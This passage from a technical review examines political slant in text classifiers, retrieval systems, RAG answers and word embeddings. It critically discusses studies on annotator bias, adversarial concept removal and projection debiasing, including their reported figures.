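For the last column, Plisiecki and colleagues removed the 459 training texts that named any of these politicians, less than 6% of the total, and retrained the model. The gaps shrank. Party and gender now explained 42% of the variation, which was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.076).

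They conclude that the bias came from the annotators' politics and not from the wording of the posts. But removing a text removes both its wording and its rating, so the retraining can't show which of them caused the bias. They also point out that the average rating of the posts about each politician didn't explain the model's scores. Those ratings came from the same annotators, though, so if the annotators had marked down posts about politicians they disliked, the averages should have helped to explain the scores. Half the politicians appeared in no more than eight or nine posts, so the averages may be too noisy to show whether this happened.

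Fifteen of the 20 annotators later answered a survey about their politics. Plisiecki and colleagues describe the results as tentative but consistent with their explanation. A better test would be to show annotators whose politics are known the same posts with the politicians' names swapped.

A follow-up study, *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding* (Plisiecki, 2026), hid the words themselves from the classifier. The new model receives only an emotional score for each word and the grammatical links between words, so it can't learn a bias against a particular name. It showed no significant party bias. For names alone, though, its estimates were so imprecise that even the original Civic Coalition gap of 5.8 points would not have been significant. Neutral sentences provide better evidence, since the gap in those fell from 3.7 points to 0.2, with a standard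 error of 1.4. The new model was also less accurate, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.72, down from 0.88.

### When ideology counts as relevance

Slant can also enter through the choice of training examples. In *Inflating Topic Relevance with Ideology*, Guo, Hwa and colleagues (2020) studied detectors that social scientists might use to collect tweets about immigration or gun control. The researchers had more than 7 million tweets from 2016 and early 2017 by people who followed either Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump but not both. Experts supplied 63 keywords for the two topics, and about three-quarters were significantly more typical of one side. Clinton's followers favoured "undocumented immigrant" and "gun reform", and Trump's favoured "illegal alien" and "second amendment".

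Guo and colleagues then built training sets from one side's keywords. They labeled every tweet that contained a keyword as relevant and an equal number of random tweets without one as irrelevant. A detector trained on such data can do well by learning how Clinton's followers write instead of learning to recognize the topic of immigration. The researchers built detectors on GloVe, BERT and ELMo, a kind of contextual embedding that predates BERT. Each detector selected the 3,000 unseen tweets it ranked most relevant to immigration, or the top 1,000 for gun control, and paid annotators judged a sample of 100.

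| Topic and model | All keywords | Clinton side's keywords | Trump side's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, GloVe | 88% | 77% | 68% |
| Immigration, ELMo | 93% | 86% | 69% |
| Immigration, BERT | 89% | 74% | 69% |
| Gun control, GloVe | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Gun control, ELMo | 82% | 77% | 75% |
| Gun control, BERT | 83% | 79% | 59% |

(The percentages are the share of retrieved tweets that were relevant.)

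Every detector retrieved fewer relevant tweets after one-sided training. The largest losses were 24 points, for ELMo on immigration and BERT on gun control, both after training on the Trump side's keywords. By comparison, Feng and colleagues' hate-speech detectors differed by only one or two points. But the one-sided training sets were also smaller; the Trump side's immigration set had a third as many relevant tweets as the full set. Training on an equally small set drawn from all the keywords would show how much of the loss is due to ideology.

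Guo and colleagues conclude that ELMo resisted the bias best and BERT worst, and suggest that larger models may pass on more of it. But with 100 judged tweets per detector, two scores must differ by about 12 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, and most of the gaps between models are smaller.

To measure the slant of the results, they compared the ratio of Clinton's followers to Trump's among the retrieved tweets with the ratio among the rest:

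$$\text{slant}=\log\frac{\text{Clinton}_{\text{retrieved}}/\text{Trump}_{\text{retrieved}}}{\text{Clinton}_{\text{rest}}/\text{Trump}_{\text{rest}}}$$

| Training set | Slant of the training set | Slant of the retrieved tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, all keywords | 0.51 | 0.40 to 0.45 |
| Immigration, Clinton side | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.69 |
| Immigration, Trump side | −0.16 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| Gun control, all keywords | 0.61 | 0.31 to 0.62 |
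| Gun control, Clinton side | 2.08 | 0.82 to 0.94 |
| Gun control, Trump side | −0.29 | −0.08 to 0.05 |

Every detector trained on one side's keywords retrieved tweets that were less slanted than its training examples. Guo and colleagues treat a slant score of zero as ideal, but Clinton's followers seem to have tweeted more about both topics, so a perfect detector would probably score above zero. The detectors trained on the Trump side's immigration keywords still leaned towards Trump compared with detectors trained on all the keywords.

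The drop from 2.08 to about 0.9 may also reflect a shortage of tweets with the Clinton side's gun-control keywords. Only 486 of the unseen tweets contained them, so more than half of the 1,000 retrieved tweets had to be others. If the detector retrieved all 486 and the others were evenly divided between the two sides, the slant would be about 0.8. The drop therefore needn't mean that the detectors had learned to ignore ideology.

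The experiment also provides little evidence about slant in word vectors themselves, because Guo and colleagues used ready-made GloVe vectors and introduced the bias through the examples.

Their remedy trains the text representation to be useless for guessing the author's side. They add a second output that predicts which candidate the author follows, and reverse its training signal before it reaches the encoder, the part of the model that turns a tweet into a vector. The encoder's loss becomes

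$$L=L_{\text{relevance}}-\alpha L_{\text{side}}$$

where α rises from 0 to 1 during training. The encoder improves when it helps to identify relevant tweets, and gets worse when it helps to identify the author's side.

The slant moved closer to zero in 16 of 18 comparisons. Guo and colleagues report little or no loss of accuracy, but that is a fair description only of BERT. BERT's accuracy when trained on the Trump side's gun-control keywords rose from 59% to 71%. Across all three models, accuracy fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons, once with GloVe from 74% to 31%. The method also requires knowing the politics of every author in the training set.

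### Searches phrased from the left and the right

Newer search systems use a text embedding model to compare a query with each document. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) audited five such models, including one from OpenAI, and a conventional keyword search. They searched about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, using 3,723 pairs of queries written by a language model. In one pair about raising the minimum wage, the left-leaning query is about how an increase would reduce poverty, and the right-leaning one is about the harm to employment and small businesses.

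All six methods returned more articles that matched the query's politics. The measure of lean is the share of right-leaning articles in the top ten minus the share of left-leaning ones. On average, the results for the two queries in a pair differed by 0.023 to 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the measure by 0.2, so the gap amounts to roughly one such replacement in every 45 to 90 results. Part of this small gap may come from returning relevant articles, since someone who asks about job losses presumably wants articles about job losses.

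Keyword search had one of the largest gaps, at 0.043, close to the 0.045 for OpenAI's embedding model. The other four embedding models had gaps between 0.023 and 0.027, so their results matched the searcher's politics less than keyword search results did.

Tang and colleagues argue that the embedding models respond to political identity beyond vocabulary, because the gaps remained after a statistical control for partisan words. But keyword search, which matches only words, kept a gap of 0.038 after the same control, so the control evidently misses much of the effect of vocabulary. They also found that a simple classifier can identify a query's politics from its vector about 85% of the time. This shows that the vector contains political information, but doesn't establish that the information affects the ranking.

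They also tested 2,552 real questions from two Reddit forums. The embedding models again favoured articles that matched the questioner's politics, but for two of the five, the gap was no longer significant once they controlled for vocabulary.

### Slant in retrieval-augmented answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a text embedding model picks documents from a collection, and a language model reads them before answering. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured how slant passes through such a system. They had the language model choose between a liberal and a conservative answer to each of 200 political questions, giving it only the document that the embedding model ranked highest. Scores run from −1 (always liberal) to 1 (always conservative).

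The documents that the original embedding model picked scored −0.43. This figure includes any slant in the collection, so it doesn't show that the embedding model itself leaned left. The last column of the table gives the score that the picked documents would need for the system's answers to balance:

| Language model | Answers without a document | Answers with a document | Document score needed for balance |
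|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

Giving the Llama and Mistral models a mostly liberal selection of documents made them less liberal, but it made a smaller Gemma model more liberal, moving its score from −0.14 to −0.25.

To find out how much the embedding model matters, Kim and colleagues retrained it to prefer conservative documents. They connected 20 versions with different degrees of slant to each language model. The slant of the answers rose roughly in a straight line with the slant of the documents, which they describe as

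$$R=s\,E+L+\varepsilon$$

Here *R*, *E* and *L* are the slants of the answers, the picked documents and the language model on its own, and ε is everything else. The slope *s* is how much of a change in the documents' slant carries over to the answers. A slope of 1 means all of it does, and a slope above 1 means amplification. If the original embedding model lies on the same line as the retrained ones, the table implies slopes of about 1.0 for Llama 405B, 0.6 for Llama 8B and 0.1 for Gemma 27B. By this rough estimate, none of the models in the table noticeably amplified the documents' slant.

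The formula is less useful for predicting a system's slant from its parts. For Llama 8B, *sE* + *L* is −1.11, which is off the scale, but the measured value was −0.50. The term for everything else is therefore 0.61, more than twice the contribution of the documents. This is probably in part because the model was instructed to base its answer on the document, which reduced the effect of the model's own slant.

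Most of these language models gave slanted answers even when the documents were balanced. To offset their liberal lean, the embedding model had to lean conservative, very slightly for Llama 405B and strongly for Mistral. An embedding model tuned for Mistral would therefore make Llama 405B's answers lean conservative. Retraining the embedding model to lean conservative also lowered a standard measure of search quality, from 0.526 to 0.481 in the worst case.

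Slant can also grow after the search, when a language model writes the answer. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) kept the embedding model from affecting the results by always supplying one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article on the same story. They split the content into single facts and identified those whose selection or emphasis could sway a reader. Across 1,907 questions, the language models repeated such facts from some sides more than from others. They call this uneven choice among sources "selective amplification", a term that does not mean the answers made stronger statements than the articles. Newer and larger models were no less biased, but the side they favoured most changed from one generation to the next. Four methods for reducing the bias worked largely by shortening the answers.

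### Embeddings that record political leaning on purpose

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, built an embedding whose numbers represent political positions. Their program groups news articles by topic and keeps the topics that outlets from both sides cover. A language model then writes a short description of the left-leaning and the right-leaning view of each topic. For healthcare funding, the left-leaning description mentions more money for public health, and the right-leaning one mentions cost control and private insurance. A second model scores how well an article fits each description, and the article's number for that topic is

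$$e=s_{\text{right}}-s_{\text{left}}$$

An article that scores 0.8 for the right-leaning view and 0.1 for the left-leaning one gets 0.7. Topics that matter little to the article get zero, so a reader can see which issues determine its political position.

On one news collection, a simple classifier using these vectors identified the political rating of an article's outlet 86% of the time, compared with 48% for an ordinary text embedding model. On another, the figures were 74% and 69%. Each article is labelled with its outlet's rating, so some of this accuracy may come from recognising house style, as with the Slovenian classifier.

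Sun and colleagues then used an ordinary embedding to find relevant articles and PRISM to choose politically different ones among them. At the same level of relevance, the results covered a wider political range than with any other embedding they tried. Political information in vectors can thus help a search engine offer more variety, although Tang and colleagues warn that someone could use it to show people more articles that match what they already believe.

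### Echo chambers and deployed products

Tang and colleagues fear that search results matching a person's politics could entrench echo chambers and add to polarisation, but they measured which articles the models returned, not what people read or believed afterwards. An echo chamber would require a feedback loop, in which slanted results lead people to ask more slanted questions or hold stronger views. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to detect that loop, and none of these studies involved users.

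None of these studies examined a deployed search engine or chatbot. Tang and colleagues came closest by testing OpenAI's commercial embedding model, but they ran it in their own search system on their own collection of articles. A public search engine may also rank pages by popularity or date, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. Sending the same paired queries to one would be a simple way to find out.

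## Separating what a phrase refers to from its partisan charge

"Estate tax" and "death tax" are two names for the same American tax on the property people leave when they die. The names have the same denotation, which is what a phrase refers to, but different connotations, because Republican opponents of the tax prefer "death tax". Word embeddings mix denotation with connotation, so a search engine built on them may return different articles for the two names.

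Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, tried to separate the two by replacing each word's vector with one for denotation and one for connotation. The idea goes back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who argued that meaning includes more than reference because statements like "undocumented workers are undocumented workers" are trivial, while statements like "undocumented workers are illegal aliens" are not, even if both phrases refer to the same people.

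Webson and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors on news and found that the neighbours of "government-run healthcare" and "economic stimulus" clustered as much by party as by policy. They feared that someone searching for "taxpayer-funded healthcare" would be at least as likely to see articles about "totalitarian" and "horror stories" as about "affordable healthcare".

### Two corpora and four versions

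The first corpus is speeches in the US Congress from 1981 to 2011. Each sentence's connotation label is the speaker's party. To label denotation, Webson and colleagues searched the speeches for bill titles. When a speech mentioned a bill, they labeled that speech and the next three with the bill and its policy topic. They dropped all other speeches, which left less than 7% of the sentences.

The second, from *SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019), is a collection of 754,000 online articles from the political coverage of 383 news outlets. Each article is labeled with its outlet's political leaning, taken from lists by media professionals. Webson and colleagues trained only on a part with 150,000 articles. Because Kiesel and colleagues had put different outlets in each part, the vectors come from fewer than 383 outlets.

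The news articles have no topic labels. As a substitute, Webson and colleagues required the denotation vectors to predict neighbouring words, as in ordinary skip-gram training. They reasoned that any meaning the political label doesn't explain must be denotation. They also tried this on the full set of speeches, which gave four versions of the model:

| Version | What the denotation vectors must predict | Sentences |
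|---|---|---|
| Congress, bills | which of 1,029 bills | 381,847 |
| Congress, topics | which of 41 policy topics | 381,847 |
| Congress, unlabeled | neighbouring words | 5,686,864 |
| News, unlabeled | neighbouring words | 3,209,933 |

Predicting a phrase's neighbours is an imperfect substitute for identifying what the phrase refers to. "Death tax", for example, tends to appear near other Republican phrases, so knowing a phrase's politics helps to predict its neighbours. Training therefore favours denotation vectors that keep the partisan information they are meant to exclude.

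### How the model splits a vector

The model starts from skip-gram vectors and learns two new vectors of 300 numbers for each word, treating common phrases such as "death tax" as single words. It represents a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words. Two classifiers, called probes, then predict the topic and the party from that average.

Training adjusts the denotation vectors to make the topic easy to predict and the party hard to predict:

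$$L_D=\sigma(\ell_{\text{topic}})+\sigma(\ell_{\text{adv}}),\qquad \ell_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log\frac{p_i}{1/n}$$

The topic loss is low when the topic probe gives the correct topic a high probability. In the adversarial loss, *p* is the probability that the party probe gives to each of the *n* parties. If the probe gives a sentence a 90% probability of being Republican, the adversarial loss is 0.37. At 60% it is 0.02, and at 50% it is zero. The function σ, the same as in skip-gram, limits how much either loss can contribute.

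Meanwhile, the party probe keeps training to predict the party as well as it can. When the vectors change to hide one sign of party, the probe can learn to use another, which training then has to remove too. The connotation vectors are trained for the opposite goals, to reveal the party and hide the topic.

Equal probabilities are a questionable target for the topic probe. Health accounts for about 9% of the topic-labeled sentences and the topic "fires" for about 0.02%, so a probe with no information would predict those shares, not 2.4% for each of the 41 topics. The connotation vectors therefore have to make the probe less accurate than it would be with no information. This should matter less when the probe predicts party and the two parties are of similar size.

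A third network combines a word's two new vectors and tries to reproduce the original:

$$\ell_{\text{recon}}=1-\cos\big(R(v_{\text{deno}},v_{\text{conno}}),\,v_{\text{original}}\big)$$

Without this reconstruction loss, the model could discard everything that doesn't help the probes. "Estate tax" and "income tax" might end up with the same denotation vector, because both indicate the topic of taxation. Webson and colleagues confirmed that when they removed the loss, the vectors kept only the features that helped the probes. But the loss applies to the two vectors together, so part of what a phrase refers to can still end up in the connotation vector. A search engine that uses only the denotation vector would lose that part.

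### How strong a probe has to be

Webson and colleagues first tried one-layer probes, but training stopped making progress while most of the unwanted information was still in the vectors. A four-layer probe trained on these vectors was as accurate as one trained on vectors that had not been split. They therefore used four layers throughout.

A simple probe can miss information. Suppose, as an invented example, that Republican sentences are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and Democratic ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the parties, so a linear probe can be right at most 75% of the time. If training has pushed its accuracy to 50%, the sentences' positions may seem to contain no information about party. A deeper probe can classify every sentence correctly by learning that the two numbers have the same sign for Republicans and opposite signs for Democrats.

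Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had already found a similar problem. The accuracy of their adversarial classifier fell to about 50%, but a new classifier trained afterwards did substantially better. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same problem in models that predict age, where even a simple logistic regression recovered much of the supposedly hidden information.

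A four-layer adversarial classifier does not guarantee that the party information is removed either. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), larger adversarial classifiers could hide more information, but the best size depended on the setup. Webson and colleagues reported which words were close together in their final vectors, but not how well a newly trained classifier could recover the party from them. Measuring closeness is a reasonable test for a search engine that compares vectors by cosine similarity, but a neural network that takes the vectors as input might still recover the party.

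Researchers also disagree about which probe to use when the goal is only measurement. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some prefer the simplest probe, so that success reflects the vectors and not the probe's own capacity, while others prefer the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates what the vectors contain. The case for a powerful probe is stronger when the goal is removal, because information that any later system can recover has not been removed.

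### Did the neighbours change?

To test the vectors, Webson and colleagues looked at each word's ten nearest neighbours and calculated the share with the same political leaning as the word itself. A word's leaning is that of the side that uses it most. The table gives the results for highly partisan words, meaning those with more than 70% of their uses on one side:

| Version | Same leaning: original | Same leaning: denotation | Same bill or topic: original | Same bill or topic: denotation |
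|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, bills | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Congress, topics | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Congress, unlabeled | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| News, unlabeled | 0.66 | 0.40 | – | – |

The version with topic labels gives the best evidence that the method can work. Its denotation vectors grouped words less by party and more by topic, and 98% of neighbours in its connotation vectors had the same leaning. But these labels come from the same speeches as the training labels, so we would expect some improvement.

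The unlabeled Congress version did not change. Webson and colleagues attribute this to the missing topic labels, but the news version also lacked them and changed the most, so some other difference between the two corpora must matter.

In the news result, the share of neighbours with matching leanings could also have fallen to 0.40 because the vectors lost partisan information or because they lost much of their meaning. Randomly chosen neighbours would match about a third of the time if the three leanings (left, centre and right) were equally common. In the labeled Congress versions, the rise in same-topic neighbours rules out a loss of meaning, but the news version has no such check. These shares also do not show whether the original vectors had amplified the slant of the news, because Webson and colleagues compared the original vectors with the new ones and not with word counts.

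They also checked pairs of phrases with supposedly the same denotation, mostly from a 2006 report that advised Republicans on word choice. The two phrases should move closer together in the denotation vectors and further apart in the connotation vectors. These are the cosines for two of the pairs:

| Pair and version | Original | Denotation | Connotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "estate tax" and "death tax" | | | |
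| Congress, bills | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Congress, topics | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| News, unlabeled | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" | | | |
| Congress, bills | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Congress, topics | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| News, unlabeled | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

The tax pair behaved as intended, but in the topic version "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" moved in the wrong direction in both sets of vectors. One reason may be that only 2,160 of about 487,000 labeled sentences were about immigration.

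In the news version, Webson and colleagues count 10 of 11 pairs as moving closer in the denotation vectors. But no pair's cosine similarity rose by more than 0.05, and three of the ten increases round to zero. A comparison with related phrases that mean different things, such as "estate tax" and "income tax", would show whether the model brings together only synonyms or all phrases on the same subject. The paper also gives learning rates for the neighbour test and the pair test that differ by a factor of 100, so the results don't show that a single set of vectors does well on both.

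### The search test

For a practical test, Webson and colleagues built a search engine with the news vectors. They chose 12 issues that mattered to voters, such as immigration and taxes, and took left-leaning and right-leaning neighbours of each from the original vectors. They entered these into Bing and collected its suggested searches. Filtering these by hand left 216 left-leaning and 194 right-leaning queries, including "anti-choice zealots" and "illegals caught voting 2016". For each query, a keyword search selected 5,000 articles, and a neural network ranked them using one of the three sets of vectors.

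With the original vectors, 57% of the top 100 articles for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets. With the denotation vectors, the results were almost balanced. But when the researchers judged the top ten articles for a sample of ten queries, they found far fewer relevant ones:

| Vectors | Diversity score, top 100 | Imbalance, left queries | Imbalance, right queries | Relevant articles in top ten |
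|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.915 | 0.215 | 0.207 | 78% |
| Denotation | 0.944 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 37% |
| Connotation | 0.914 | 0.147 | 0.153 | 64% |

(A higher diversity score means that different leanings are spread more evenly through the ranking. Imbalance is a Gini index, which is zero when all leanings have equal shares.)

A hundred judged articles per set of vectors is a small sample, but a fall from 78% to 37% is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

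For a search engine, this loss of relevance defeats the purpose. Suppose relevant articles had the same mix of outlets as the results in general. With the original vectors, about 3.4 of every ten results for a right-leaning query would then be relevant articles from outlets that are not right-leaning (43% of 7.8). With the denotation vectors, the number would be 1.9 if such outlets supplied half of the results, or 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. A conservative reader would see fewer useful articles from other outlets than before.

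The irrelevant articles may even have produced some of the balance, since articles that have little to do with a query are less likely to match its politics. The results for the connotation vectors also suggest this, because those vectors were meant to keep partisan information but still gave less imbalance than the original vectors. For left-leaning queries, they gave less imbalance than even the denotation vectors. Ranking the 5,000 preselected articles at random would show how much balance a search engine can get by ignoring the query.

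Webson and colleagues suggest that topic labels might improve precision. The topic version's better results make this plausible, but the researchers used only the unlabeled news vectors in the search test.

### Why relevance suffered

Like Xiao and colleagues' hashtag scores, the party label measures who uses a phrase, not only its connotation. The highly partisan words from Congress include "mining", "bridges", "hunger" and "Joliet", a city in Illinois. To hide which party uses "Joliet", the model has to remove some information about what the word refers to.

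*Dialectograms* (2023) found similar differences in content between a Republican and a Democratic forum on Reddit. Republicans used "juvenile" in connection with violence, arrest and prison, while Democrats used it in connection with reform, legal defence and bail. These differences concern policy more than feelings towards the other side, but a party probe would not distinguish between the two.

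*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) explains how this damages vectors. Suppose each article has one number for subject and one for tone. A right-wing article on border security is at (1, 1), and a left-wing article on climate change is at (−1, −1). Tone alone would identify the side, but a classifier trained to separate the articles as widely as possible gives subject and tone equal weight. Changing the vectors to make that classifier fail can therefore remove information about the subject.

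Kumar and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that adversarial training can leave the unwanted information in place, destroy useful information, or do both. In their experiments on four datasets, it did leave some of the unwanted information. In political text, party and subject are so closely related that both problems are likely.

Later research on other attributes, such as gender and race, has found the same trade-off. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much other information can remain in vectors once they contain nothing about an attribute. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), removing more dimensions eventually hid the attribute only slightly better but made the vectors much less useful. But *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that less was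 lost with vectors from more capable language models, which already separate different kinds of information better.

The design in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) may avoid one weakness of Webson and colleagues' model. Like their model, it reconstructs the original vectors, but it uses a cleaned vector and the value of the unwanted attribute, such as a party label, instead of two long vectors. A party label is too small to store what "estate tax" refers to, so the cleaned vector has to keep that information. The paper proves that if reconstruction were perfect and the cleaned vector were statistically independent of the attribute, no classifier could detect the attribute from it.

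Removing information can even improve relevance if it is mostly a distraction. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used a linear method to remove information about a document's source from modern text embeddings. When they grouped newspaper articles and summaries of congressional bills by similarity, the groups matched policy topics better for all ten embedding models, and performance on a standard search benchmark did not fall. Whether a text is a bill or a newspaper article is a poor clue to its topic, but its politics may be a good one, so removing partisan slant may not bring the same improvement.

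A search engine can also change the ranking without changing the vectors. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) starts with articles already known to be relevant and moves up those that differ in viewpoint from the ones above them. An adjustable weight sets the balance between relevance and variety. PRISM, the embedding of political positions by Sun and colleagues, follows the same principle. Reranking seems a better way to offer varied results than altering the vectors, because the vectors keep the information needed to find relevant articles.

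Either approach needs a suitable measure of variety. Webson and colleagues measured it by the leanings of outlets, but two articles from opposing outlets can express the same view. In *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020) tested several measures on simulated rankings and found that the best one depends on the situation.

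### Do the paired phrases mean the same thing?

The method assumes that paired phrases differ only in connotation. Political scientists often make a similar assumption. In *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"*, Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes (2013) call the competing names for immigrants "equivalency frames" and distinguish them from the ways politicians present immigration policies.

Even "estate tax" and "death tax", which refer to the same law, differ in more than tone. "Death tax" suggests that everyone's death brings a tax bill, but according to the Tax Policy Center's *I was framed!*, about 50,500 estates owed the tax in 2001, equal to roughly 2% of deaths that year. A reader who knows only the name "death tax" could easily form a false belief about who pays.

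The phrases in other test pairs differ more clearly in meaning. Waterboarding is only one method of interrogation, and a single-payer health system can pay private doctors, which many people would not call socialised medicine. Whether campaign spending is political speech is disputed in both politics and law. Giving the two phrases in each of these pairs similar vectors would hide distinctions that a search engine needs.

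Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about this in *Framing the Narrative*, which tests the language models behind ten chatbots. They asked each policy question twice, changing only contested terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed ones. They note that the terms may not be strictly equivalent, and treat any built-in assumptions as part of the political signal. This works for measuring how wording affects answers, but anyone trying to remove the signal has to decide which assumptions belong to a term's denotation.

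Connotation also covers much more than party. Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations*, define six aspects of connotation, including politeness, sentiment and emotional association. Webson and colleagues acknowledge that party is only part of connotation, but focus on it because they consider that much of American political debate can be reduced to party.

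A later system reused their list of partisan phrases but not their vectors. Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan (2021), in *ENTRUST*, used the list to find arguments on Reddit and trained a language model to reword them in more trustworthy language without changing their meaning. On a five-point scale, readers rated the original arguments 3.24 for trustworthiness and the reworded ones 3.52. But in one example the system replaced "marriage licenses" with "legal marriage equality", which is surely more partisan.

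The opposite problem occurs when both parties use the same phrase for different things. *Frankly Speaking* describes "election integrity" as strategically ambiguous. Webson and colleagues' model gives the phrase one denotation vector for both parties, so it can't represent two meanings. Hofmann and colleagues computed separate vectors for each forum, which allows a phrase to have different meanings, and their method doesn't assume that there are only two political sides.

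## Other ways of removing political slant

Webson and colleagues trained new vectors to hide a phrase's political slant, and other researchers have retrained the embedding model or removed documents from the training text. An older, much simpler method takes finished vectors and subtracts the part that lies along a political axis.

### Subtracting a political direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues used this method, called projection, to remove gender bias. With a single word pair, such as "republican" (*x*) and "democrat" (*y*), the new vector of any other word *w* is

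$$w_d=w-\frac{w\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b,\qquad b=x-y$$

The fraction measures how far *w* extends along the axis *b*. Subtracting that multiple of *b* leaves a vector perpendicular to the axis, so the word scores zero on it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection is equivalent to training on a corpus that treats *x* and *y* alike.

1. After projection, *w*<sub>d</sub>·(*x* − *y*) is zero.
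2. Assume, as for the expected RIPA scores, that the context vectors are multiples of the word vectors. Then *w*<sub>d</sub>·(*x*<sub>c</sub> − *y*<sub>c</sub>) is zero too.
3. If the vectors reproduce the table of PMI values exactly, this second product is the difference between the word's PMI with *x* and its PMI with *y*. A difference of zero means that the word is equally associated with both.

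As with the expected RIPA scores, real vectors meet these assumptions only roughly. In practice, users must also keep the vectors' original lengths, rather than rescale them to the same length as Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested, because the lengths contain information about the counts. If they use several word pairs, they must remove every direction that the pairs' differences span, whereas most people remove only the main one.

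Even if all these conditions hold, the theorem covers only the chosen pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a word can be unbiased between "man" and "woman" but still biased between "policeman" and "policewoman", because the difference between the second two may point in another direction. Here is an invented political example, in which "republican" minus "democrat" is (2, 0, 0) and "gop" minus "dems" is (2, 1, 0). The scores are RIPA values, with positive ones on the Republican side:

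| Word | Original vector | After projection | Score on "republican"–"democrat", before and after | Score on "gop"–"dems", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aliens | (2, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | 2 and 0 | 0.89 |
| criminal | (1, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.89 |
| undocumented | (−2, −1, 2) | (0, −1, 2) | −2 and 0 | −0.45 |
| families | (−1, −1, 2) | (0, −1, 2) | −1 and 0 | −0.45 |

Projecting out the direction between "republican" and "democrat" makes "aliens", "criminal", "undocumented" and "families" look neutral between those two words, but all four still lean on the axis from "dems" to "gop". "Aliens" also stays close to "criminal", and "undocumented" to "families". The cosine similarity within each pair rises from 0.95 to 1.

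Removing the second axis as well would leave only the third number. All four vectors would then point in the same direction, so "aliens" and "undocumented" would become synonyms, but so would "criminal" and "families". Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, so each extra pair would remove less from them.

Projection also removes associations that are true. Applying it to every word would make a Republican senator's name equally close to both parties. For gender, researchers exempt words such as "king" and "queen", but finding the words to exempt is difficult. Bolukbasi and colleagues automatically extended a small list of these words, and the longer list included "wolf_cub" but not "godfather". With that list, projection kept only 16.5% of the stronger legitimate analogies and 80.0% of the stronger stereotyped ones.

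Ethayarajh and colleagues did better by building a second direction from stereotyped pairs such as "doctor" and "midwife". They changed a word only if it lay further along this direction than along the ordinary gender direction. This kept 94.9% of the legitimate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. A political version would need separate lists of legitimate and slanted associations, and the two parties would probably disagree about where many of the words belong.

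### Gender clusters after projection

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much gender information remains after projection. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words from Bolukbasi and colleagues' original vectors, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used a program to sort the words into two clusters without any gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender 99.9% of the time before projection and 92.5% afterwards.

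A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words identified the original gender of 98.3% of another 4,000 such words before projection and 88.9% afterwards. "Nurse" was then no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Projection changes each word's relation to the gender axis but leaves most distances between ordinary words nearly the same.

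Some of what remains reflects subject matter rather than stereotype. The most female words included "petite" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training_camp", so the clusters partly separate the body and family life from sport. A method that removed those clusters would also remove information about subject matter. Webson and colleagues' search test suggests that the same problem would arise in politics.

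Projection is less reliable for politics than for gender because political vocabulary changes. New names like "Trumpcare" keep appearing, and the theorem doesn't cover pairs that weren't on the list. Words also change political sides, as #alllivesmatter seems to have done, and the main political division can itself change, as it did on Reddit after 2016. Someone would have to keep adding pairs, and each one can remove another dimension from the vectors. Removing the full span of Gordon and colleagues' 20 pairs could remove 20 of the 100 dimensions in their embeddings.

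### Rewriting partisan news

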